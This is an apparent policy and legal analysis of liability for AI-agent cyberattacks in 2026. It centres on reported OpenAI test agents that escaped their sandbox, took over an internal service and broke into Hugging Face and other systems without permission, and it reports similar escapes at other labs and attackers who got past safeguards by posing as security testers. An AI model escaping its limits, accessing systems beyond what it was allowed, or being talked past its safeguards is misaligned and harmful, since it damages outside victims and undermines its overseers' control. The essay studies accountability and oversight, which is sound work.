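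The facts alleged go well beyond the July attack. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers allege that:

- OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet tested them without adequate safeguards in an environment they could escape;
- it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and failed to follow its own internal policies;
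- it assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- its agents also attacked or entered other systems without permission, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information;
- it admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident.

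OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap is a good reason to ask for the full list, but it doesn't show that OpenAI hid 50 break-ins, because an agent can escape its limits without reaching anyone else's computer. Outsiders also can't work out how often agents escape without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

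The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties, because no federal regulator supervises that work.

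OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It also said it had improved safety since the summer. Bonta insisted that people should answer for what the agents did: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

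OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry is true, but it is a weak defence of this test, because an escape is easier to foresee when other companies' agents also escape. The point could help OpenAI if its precautions were as good as anyone's, as the state would then have to explain what a reasonable developer would have done instead. OpenAI's own report will be useful to both sides. It documents the missed warnings, but also shows staff investigating alerts and repairing flaws in the week before the attack.

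The nuisance claim may be harder to prove. The July attack mainly harmed one company, so the state has to persuade the court that OpenAI's continuing tests endanger the public. The claim about misleading statements depends more on what OpenAI promised and whether it kept those promises. A victory for the state would do little for Hugging Face, which isn't a party to the case and could not collect the civil penalties.

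### What the federal government could and could not do

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation in September. He cited "new, disturbing evidence" in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026). Senators can demand documents and question witnesses, but they can't fine a company or order it to change its tests.

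The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), and no federal criminal case had become public by early December. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for deceptive claims, much as California is doing, but only after companies have made the claims and someone has found reason to doubt them.

No federal agency had the power to approve the test in advance, set standards for the sandbox or order OpenAI to stop after the takeover in June. After the attack, none could compel OpenAI to accept an independent safety investigation, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a plane crash without the airline's consent. A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks.

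OpenAI also had no general federal duty to report what its agents had done. CISA's rule under the 2022 incident-reporting act would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours (SC Media (2026), *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*). In November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino (2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Once in effect, it will require reports from the organisation that suffers the incident. If both companies counted as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face would have to report the break-in, and OpenAI might have to report the takeover of its own computers but would not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

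### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations during the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies, and a Meta model breached an outside firm during a security test.

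These cases suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Many researchers at the leading developers told CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, though this is a rough guess. The confirmed cases don't show which developer is safest, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

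### The October guidance

On 16 October, CISA, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CAISI (whose name now also refers to "super intelligence") issued joint advice on preventing and handling such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies advise developers to give agents no more access than a task requires and to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They also recommend that developers practise for incidents, build ways to stop agents quickly and bring in independent auditors, and that senior executives help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress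 earlier that month that companies were doing almost exactly that because staff could not read so many records.

The definitions may be the most useful part of the new advice. They start with the agent, whereas ordinary cybersecurity rules start with the computer that someone attacks. The advice defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits set for it, whether or not they harm an outsider. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

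Under these definitions, the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May looks like a near-miss, and the successful one on 26 May looks like a control incident. A developer following the advice would have treated the agents' behaviour as a safety problem more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders in June seem to have treated it mainly as odd network activity from a known test.

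The advice also asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but it sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. Critics told CyberScoop that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few small nonprofits, including METR, to check their work, and asked why they don't use established security firms. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, after the July attack. A security firm can reconstruct a break-in, while METR studies why the agents attempted it.

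### Reporting incidents before they cause harm

Hugging Face, the victim, had the warning system that worked best in July. It is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, whereas a rural hospital or small supplier might never have noticed the agents. Developers are better placed to detect these incidents because they hold the records of what their agents did. This is a strong argument for requiring the company running the agents to report incidents, including when it is only testing the agents.

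When the duty to report begins matters as much as who has it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the break-in and told the public a day later, so a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovering an attack would have changed little. A duty to report serious control incidents could have applied from late May, before anyone outside the company had lost data. It would also have let officials compare OpenAI's experience with that of its competitors, whose agents were escaping in the same months.

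An earlier report might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board in June and advised that the test could continue. Officials given the same facts might have made the same judgement, and in any case they had no power to stop the test.

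## The case for holding model developers responsible

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of AI safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley also wants developers held liable but is asking for new legislation, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

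The general case for making developers responsible rests on five claims:

- They create the capability that does the damage.
- They know more than anyone else about what their models can do.
- They control who can use a model and with what safeguards.
- They profit from it.
- They can prevent some harm more cheaply than thousands of potential victims can.

None of these claims is enough on its own to hold a developer responsible. A carmaker, for example, profits from the cars that bank robbers use to escape, but nobody expects it to repay the bank. The case is strongest when all five claims are true of the same company.

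### A duty to take care, to pay or to test

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would impose a duty of care on developers. Their bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would break the law if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who only runs an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Every frontier model can now hack, so most cases against developers would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

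Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further in a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters to victims like the supplier in case B, who has no contract with anyone involved.

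The AI LEAD Act would apply product-liability law to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a lawsuit.

A duty to test before release differs from all of these because a developer could break it without harming anyone. Enforcing it would not depend on a victim finding the right defendant, but it would not settle who pays when a model passes its tests and later causes harm. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, since OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of test such a law might require. Congress would also need to regulate how developers run dangerous tests.

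### Creating the capability, and the criminal who misuses it

Hacking skill increasingly comes from the model, and less from the user or the surrounding software. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of cochise, an existing tool for automated penetration testing, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. Most of that gain presumably came from the companies that trained the models.

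Developers can argue that the criminal, not the company, decides to attack. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Another model sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for these crimes just because its model made them possible, but a general rule of strict liability for misuse would make it pay.

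The objection is weaker when the model writes the exploit itself and the developer has done little to prevent it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when a developer blames the user for getting past its safeguards, courts should accept this defence only if the user's method was sophisticated. Otherwise, a developer could install weak safeguards and use their failure as an excuse.

The criminal in case A only claimed to be a security tester. Spies had told Claude the same story in 2025, so a developer should now expect it. Real testers say this too, so the developer can't refuse everyone who does, but it can ask for proof. OpenAI has let users verify their identity for high-risk security work since February 2026. A criminal's choice to attack is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every misuse, but it doesn't excuse them from checking a claim that attackers are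 known to make.

### What developers know, and what lawsuits might discourage them from learning

Developers have test results, training records and logs of customers' activity that outsiders can't see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites this to argue for strict liability for catastrophic harm. In a summary of its model bill, it calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" for victims when a few companies hold the evidence. It also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses, which can do little to test or fix the model.

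"Impossible" is too strong a word. Ramakrishnan notes that the family of a teenager who killed himself has made detailed allegations against OpenAI, including that it rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. But such families can often read the conversations with the chatbot, while a supplier that discovers an agent has been on its server starts with much less evidence.

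Ramakrishnan proposes a remedy that stops short of strict liability. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a human, its behaviour alone would be enough evidence of carelessness for the victim to get the case to a jury. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it showed that it had taken care. Either version would help the supplier, who knows what the agent did but not how the developer trained or monitored it.

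American courts also need not excuse a developer because its competitors take no more care than it does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver, even though many other tugs had none either. OpenAI's argument that every major AI company has trouble with escaping agents would therefore not settle whether its own precautions were reasonable.

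The prospect of lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking hard for dangerous behaviour in their models, because recording what they find creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on liability alone, since the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is one of the best public sources on what went wrong, but it also documents the missed warnings at the centre of California's lawsuit, so the next company in that position may publish less.

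Legislators could reduce this problem while keeping liability. Hawley and Murphy's standard covers what a developer should have known, so a company could not escape liability by choosing not to look for risks. A duty to test would further weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. Congress could also bar plaintiffs from using incident reports in court, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

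### Control over release, and models that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once. It can filter requests, close accounts and, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, shut the model off. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She would also hold the companies that host and deploy models partly responsible when their choices contribute to the harm.

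A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever runs the model liable. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, for example, Google would be responsible for what Kimi did. This would work well for a business that carelessly deploys an open-weight model, but it adds little when a criminal runs the model, because the criminal is already liable and may be impossible to find.

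Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can hold a developer liable for carelessly publishing a model's weights or carelessly letting someone steal them. Product liability would often not apply in either case because the developer has not sold anything.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take all its precautions beforehand, and users may be able to undo them. According to 葉's report, the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this, though his company sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

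Ramakrishnan expects the effect of releasing a capable model to change over time. When many available models can already carry out serious attacks, publishing one more may help defenders more than attackers. A court applying a duty of care could take that into account. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the attacks its model assisted, even if the release had prevented many more.

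### Profit, and the benefits that go to other people

It seems fair that a company should pay for the damage done by a product it profits from. An English judge said much the same about dangerous machines in 1880, adding that if the owner's profits could not cover the damage, the public should not have to tolerate the machine.

Ramakrishnan objects that developers receive only part of the value their models create. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a popular program and the program's maker fixes it. Thousands of hospitals and shops become safer, and most pay the model's developer nothing. If the developer must pay for every attack its model assists but gets no credit for the attacks it prevents, it has a reason to restrict the model more than is good for the public.

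Hugging Face ran into such restrictions in July when it tried to reconstruct the break-in. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its questions because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Forkast. It used open-weight models instead.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who favours strict liability, would deal with the problem by subsidising AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer with a generous subsidy would still want to block any request that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy would have to reward specific abilities in specific circumstances, and few agencies could run such a scheme.

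Verified access seems more practical. A developer can loosen restrictions for a hospital's security team without loosening them for everyone, if the team has registered before it needs help. Small operators would still be difficult to serve because they may have no security staff to register.

### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

*AI Agents & Liability*, a paper on how machine-learning research could inform the law, asks, "Who is best able to prevent harms?" Legal scholars often look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the loss, it has a reason to prevent the loss.

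The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 small operators use the same accounting software, and there is a 2% chance in a given year that attackers will use a particular AI model to disrupt them all. The attack would cost $800 million in total, so that year's expected loss is $16 million.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of the attack afterwards | Reduction in expected loss | Reduction per dollar spent |
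|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a strong safeguard | $5 million | 1% | $8 million | $1.60 |
| Each operator spends $20,000 on security | $200 million | 0.5% | $12 million | $0.06 |
| The developer adds a safeguard that attackers can easily remove | $5 million | 1.9% | $0.8 million | $0.16 |

The operators would reduce the risk most, but they would spend $200 million to save $12 million. A strong safeguard from the developer saves $3 million more than it costs, but if attackers can easily remove it, the result is a net loss of $4.2 million. A $5 million safeguard pays for itself only if it brings the chance of an attack below about 1.4%. The argument for making the developer act depends on how well the safeguard works, so it is much stronger for a hosted model than for one whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

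With the same figures, a duty of care and strict liability would have different effects. Under a duty of care, a developer that left out the strong safeguard would look careless, because spending $5 million would have saved $8 million. A developer that installed it might owe nothing if the attack happened anyway. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay an average of $16 million a year in damages without the safeguard and $8 million with it. Either rule would give the developer good reason to install the safeguard, but they differ in who bears the remaining $8 million and in whether a developer that earns less than that from the model would keep selling it.

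The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. Most importantly, the operators' spending would also protect them from other attacks, such as those using stolen passwords or older hacking tools. The spending would pay for itself if it prevented another $188 million in losses, or $18,800 per operator, which is quite plausible for a hospital that could lose millions in a single attack. The developer's safeguard might also stop attacks on other victims, so the table may undervalue it too.

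Attackers can also switch models. If half of the attacks the safeguard would have stopped happened anyway with another company's model, the chance would fall only to 1.5%, and the safeguard would save $4 million, less than it costs. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to every developer with a comparable model. The safeguard may also hinder legitimate work, and if that cost defenders more than $3 million, the safeguard would do more harm than good.

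Finally, nobody knows the probabilities of harm. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails against their own attacks, but they can't infer from this how many attackers will try or what else those attackers could use. A court would have to compare rough estimates, and the best answer would often be for the developer and the operators each to take some precautions.

### Whether advanced AI is ultrahazardous

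Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, thinks courts could avoid much of this difficulty. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI to dynamite blasting and the handling of nuclear waste, which are already subject to strict liability because care cannot remove the danger. Developers themselves say that their models are becoming much better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. Porcaro infers that some risk to other people's computers will always remain.

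Under his proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it could each have to pay the full cost of the harm. Judges and juries would not need to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where research changes every few months. He also expects stiff financial penalties to produce better safeguards than voluntary meetings have.

American courts often consult the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, when they apply the doctrine. The latest edition limits the doctrine to risks of physical harm and excludes activities in common use. Courts have also generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The table shows how these factors apply to two things that developers do.

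| Factor | Selling access to a frontier model | Testing a model's hacking skill with its safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| High risk despite reasonable care | Arguable, since some attackers will get past any safeguard | Arguable, though better isolation and monitoring could prevent many escapes |
| Risk of physical harm | Possible if attackers reach a hospital or water system, but most losses are data or money | The same |
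| Not in common use | Increasingly hard to argue as more companies build capable models | Yes, since few organisations run such tests |
| Danger comes from the defendant's own activity | Usually not, because a customer chooses to attack | Yes |

Porcaro admits that the requirement of physical harm is a problem for his argument, but thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially when a cyberattack leads to physical harm. The doctrine is also harder to apply to selling access to a model, because courts treat selling guns as ordinary business and attribute the danger to their misuse. Ramakrishnan expects more developers' models to gain dangerous abilities, which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

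The argument is stronger for internal tests. Porcaro calls the OpenAI incident a "perfect example", and it meets the requirements that Ramakrishnan thinks would defeat most claims over misuse, since OpenAI was using the model itself and few companies do such work. But OpenAI's later report weakened the comparison with dynamite, because it showed that staff had weeks of warnings and restarted the tests after agents had taken over an internal service. A court might conclude that ordinary care would have prevented the break-in, and Hugging Face could then show that OpenAI was at fault without a special doctrine. The escapes at Anthropic, Google and Meta are better evidence that some risk remains even at careful companies, although outsiders don't know how careful those companies were.

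State legislatures could declare certain AI activities ultrahazardous without waiting for a court to extend the doctrine, but they would still have to define those activities. Ramakrishnan asks where the line would fall between a model that can attack infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in complicated software and one that finds flaws in simple software. He argues that the only sensible way to draw it is to ask how much harm each model is likely to do and whether there is a good reason to release it. Courts already consider such questions when they apply a duty of care.

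Weil doubts that courts would ask whether it was reasonable to build a model with poorly understood abilities in the first place. In an essay in Noema, he observes that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In the same way, a court might examine only a developer's filters and tests. Strict liability would make the developer itself consider whether to build the model, because it would have to pay for the harm whether or not it had been careful.

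This is the best argument for going beyond a duty of care. It is most persuasive when a developer alone decides to put strangers at risk, such as by running a test in which it switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to hack. Strict liability for such tests would also largely preserve the model's defensive benefits, because the developer could still sell it to defenders under the ordinary rules. It might discourage some useful tests, so it would work best alongside a duty to carry them out.

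### Competition with China

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that liability could endanger AI development by American companies. It compares AI to technologies that much of the economy depends on, such as electricity. American law largely protects the providers of these technologies from lawsuits over misuse. The paper also argues that any liability rule for frontier AI would probably become strict liability in practice.

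The comparison with power companies supports a narrower rule that could protect developers from claims over ordinary misuse while holding them responsible for their own tests and for agents that break into strangers' systems. People can sue a power company for carelessly leaving a live wire in the street, but nobody sues one because a burglar used an electric drill. Ramakrishnan also points out that negligence law already applies to AI developers, and American companies have stayed ahead under it, although courts have hardly tested it on cyberattacks.

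The more serious worry is that American companies would make their models refuse too much. Customers might then move to Chinese open-weight models with weaker safeguards, and the United States would lose business without becoming safer. Strict liability for every misuse could well have this effect, but a duty to check a customer's claim to be a security tester probably would not, since most customers never need a model to write an exploit.

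### Losses too large to pay

A large developer can be judgment-proof too. A company with $500 million in annual revenue might not survive an $800 million judgment, so the prospect of a larger one would give it no further financial reason to be careful.

Ramakrishnan thinks insurers would struggle to cover general-purpose models because the models have so many possible misuses. He cites courts that refused to hold the makers of non-defective components liable for other companies' defective products, partly because the makers could not have insured against such unpredictable risks.

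Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers more for smaller incidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 agent escapes cost $40,000 each and the other causes $100 billion in damage, which the developer could never pay. Spread over the 999 minor escapes, the catastrophic loss comes to about $100 million each. A court could add roughly that amount to a $40,000 claim as punitive damages. The developer would then be charged for the risk of a catastrophe while it could still pay, which would give it a reason to prevent one.

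The idea deals directly with bankruptcy, but it would require a large change in the law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil says his version would have to apply without either. The amount would also depend on a guess about how often a minor escape turns into a disaster. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the added charge should be about $1 million. For the largest risks, a duty to take precautions in advance seems more reliable than damages calculated from such a guess. Compulsory insurance might help with losses between these extremes, and it could also influence how developers behave.

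### How well the argument fits the three test cases

The argument fits case B best, if the developer hosts the model behind the wholesaler's agent. The developer trained the model, can watch for break-ins across all its customers and can correct the behaviour once for everyone. No criminal chose to attack the supplier, and defenders gain nothing from an agent that enters other people's computers while checking prices. The supplier had no practical way to know the agent was coming.

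Current law protects this victim poorly. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might commit a break-in that would be a crime for a human, yet leave nobody legally liable. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial losses when a model acts much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also let the supplier use the break-in itself as evidence of carelessness. These changes would remove the two main obstacles to the supplier's claim. The wholesaler should still bear part of the cost if it gave the agent needless access or ignored earlier trouble, because the developer can't supervise every customer's instructions.

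Case A is less clear. The developer controlled the account and could have checked the criminal's claim to be a security tester. But the hospital had left a known flaw unpatched for six weeks, and the patch would have protected it from anyone exploiting that flaw, whichever model they used. The hospital may therefore have been able to prevent the loss at the lowest cost, unless taking its records offline to install the patch would have been very costly or dangerous. A duty of care would let a court divide the loss between the developer and the hospital according to what each failed to do.

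The argument is weakest in case C. The foreign company created the capability, but it could not stop the attacker from removing the safeguards, and it may have earned nothing from a model it gave away. An American court could judge whether publishing the weights was careless. But the payroll company would probably never collect money from a developer abroad, and a stricter rule for American developers would not change that.

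## The case for placing responsibility on government, software makers and operators

In case A the hospital left a known flaw unpatched for six weeks, and in case C an attacker removed the safeguards from a model that its foreign developer could no longer control. A rule that applied only to model developers would not address much of what went wrong in either case. The government is responsible for defending the country, software makers introduced the flaws that attackers exploit, and operators and deployers decide which systems are exposed to the internet and what an AI agent may do on them.

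Some people raise these points to hold more parties responsible, and others to excuse the developer. Each additional party that a court finds at fault can reduce the developer's share of the compensation, but a hospital's carelessness doesn't improve the developer's safeguards.

### National defence as the state's task

Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and an organization such as a hospital cannot be expected to fight a foreign state. Only the government can lawfully spy on such a group, impose sanctions on its members or attack its computers. It can also bring together competing companies that would rather not reveal their weaknesses to one another.

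Kertai and Castro made this case in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They argued that officials had concentrated on protecting AI systems and had done little about attackers who use AI against other systems. They wanted agencies and developers to test models together in realistic attacks and to share early warnings of new techniques. They also asked Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits to help pay for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems. They put the cost of cyberattacks to the country at tens of billions of dollars a year. If losses were $20 billion a year, the programme would pay for itself by preventing 2.5% of one year's losses.

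The armed forces do not protect private networks. Emerson Brooking, who worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, calls the belief that they do "a broad misunderstanding" (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). The federal government gave the job of civilian cyber defense to CISA.

Whatever the budget, the national-defence argument fits spies well, criminals less well and stray AI agents hardly at all, because deterrence doesn't work equally well against all three. A foreign government may hold back if it fears retaliation, but a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members has less to fear. An AI agent that strays into a supplier's server while checking prices has no government behind it to threaten.

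### What CISA can do in late 2026

Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump returned to office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Nick Andersen, the acting director, planned to hire 300 people, less than a third of the number lost. In September, about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out what CISA can no longer do.

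The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. One nominee withdrew after months of waiting. The current nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. At a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing on 19 November, he promised senators an analysis of the gaps left by the cuts (Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also denied that the Capitol came under attack on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned holds, which can delay a confirmation vote. A delay would matter because Democrats take control of the Senate in January (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

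CISA's funding is just as uncertain. Trump's proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would give the agency about $2.49 billion, which McKay puts at $386 million below its 2025 funding. Clark and Mannix (2026) describe a cut of $700 million that could lead to 900 more layoffs (*This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). House Republicans drafted a bill with $2.4 billion, which Democrats called a $250 million cut (CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*). These estimates probably use different baselines, which makes them hard to compare, but all of them are cuts. Congress has not settled the agency's budget, and a stopgap law funds the government only until 11 December.

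Lawmakers have softened some of the cuts. Negotiators agreed in January 2026 to fund "critical" positions at CISA (Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee has since voted to move $100 million of earlier funding to the agency's core work (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*). Neither step comes close to restoring what CISA had two years ago.

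In late August CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment to critical infrastructure operators. The agency said it was removing redundant services, while McKay links the decision to shortages of staff and money. The loss matters little to a large bank, which can hire a security firm. But James Lewis, a researcher who helped to shape earlier cyber policy, told McKay about local water utilities with around 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". A utility like that may never have had an outside assessment except from CISA.

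Lewis's example also suggests that the cuts aren't to blame for everything. He met one large state's utilities association two years ago, before the cuts, and said it was "helpless back then". LoSapio told senators that he didn't necessarily believe "more money means more security", though he said he would ask for more if his analysis showed a need. He is right that an agency can waste money, but assessing a water plant takes a trained person's time, and CISA now has about a third fewer people.

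### Responsibility without resources

In June the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that Executive Order 14409 gave CISA and the NSA new duties without explaining who would carry them out. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that Treasury, which seemed to be filling the gap, knows banking but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risk. The center thinks Congress has to act because only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models.

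Giving an agency a duty without funding it can leave an operator worse off than if the agency had openly refused the duty. The manager of a small water utility might read that CISA helps to protect critical infrastructure and put off hiring a consultant, even though CISA has ended the assessment he needed. The company that made his control software assumes that he follows federal advice, and the developer of the attacker's AI model assumes that the government has warned essential services. After an attack, each of them could say that someone else was supposed to prevent it.

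The manager would also be unlikely to get compensation from the government, because federal law largely shields agencies from lawsuits over policy choices, such as which services to fund. CISA answers to Congress and the president, who are cutting its budget. Holding the government responsible can therefore lead to political accountability, but it seldom compensates victims.

CISA's weakness is a reason to fund the work that only a government can do, such as indicting foreign spies, since private companies cannot take it over. The state's role does not excuse developers, however. LoSapio called CISA "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system", and a city's emergency line does not relieve landlords of their duty to install safe wiring. In case A, a well-funded CISA might have persuaded the hospital to patch sooner, but it could not have checked whether the developer's new customer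 was really a security tester.

### Liability for insecure code

An exploit takes advantage of a flaw that somebody wrote into the software. Exploits are the most common way in among the intrusions that Google observes, according to *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), a statement to a House subcommittee by a vice president of the company's threat-intelligence group. A software maker can remove a flaw once for every customer. If it doesn't, each customer has to guard against the flaw separately, usually without being able to see the code. The maker can therefore often prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but its contracts usually protect it from paying for the damage. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy would have changed that.

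There is a very good case for holding software makers responsible for flaws like SQL injection, which programmers have known how to avoid for decades. A maker that still sells software with such a flaw saves a little money but passes a much larger cost to its customers. AI increases that cost by helping more attackers find the flaw and write an exploit.

AI developers have made a similar point about other companies' code. In a cybersecurity plan from April 2026, OpenAI listed "insecure-by-design software" and flaws in widely used open-source components among the weaknesses facing defenders. OpenAI still concluded that developers should not release their cyber capabilities without limits, though it also opposed confining them to a few selected organisations.

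The argument is harder to apply to software that nobody sells. A volunteer who had to pay for a hospital's losses would probably stop publishing code, and many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. The 2023 strategy instead placed liability on the company that builds a free component into a commercial product. That works for the records company that used the two volunteers' library, but not for a utility whose own technician downloaded the library. The utility has to bear the loss itself because there is no seller.

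Software makers are harder to hold responsible for old systems. A maker may have gone out of business, or may have sold a program 20 years ago with a promise of ten years' support. Its code may have met the standards of the time. Making the company pay now would punish it for failing to predict attacks that did not yet exist, and it could no longer spread the cost over future sales. A maker that still charges for maintenance has a much weaker excuse. Otherwise the burden falls on whoever keeps the old system running, which may be a hospital with a working scanner and no money for a new one.

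### Flaws that only a frontier model could find

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Kertai and Castro explain that it let an attacker crash any machine running the system simply by connecting to it. The programmers made the mistake, but OpenBSD is known for careful review, and nobody had reported the flaw before. A court applying a duty of care could hardly call them negligent for missing it. Under strict liability they would have to pay even though reasonable effort would not have caught the flaw.

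Once a good AI scan is cheap, a company that sells a new program in 2027 without running one may look as careless as the tugboat owner with no radio, even if its competitors skipped the scan too.

But AI developers' decisions about access partly determine how much care a software maker can take. In April, a small company outside Project Glasswing could not have scanned its code with Mythos Preview. Public models have improved since then, but their safeguards may block some security work. An AI developer that asks software makers to meet a higher standard therefore has a reason to let them use its model at a price they can afford.

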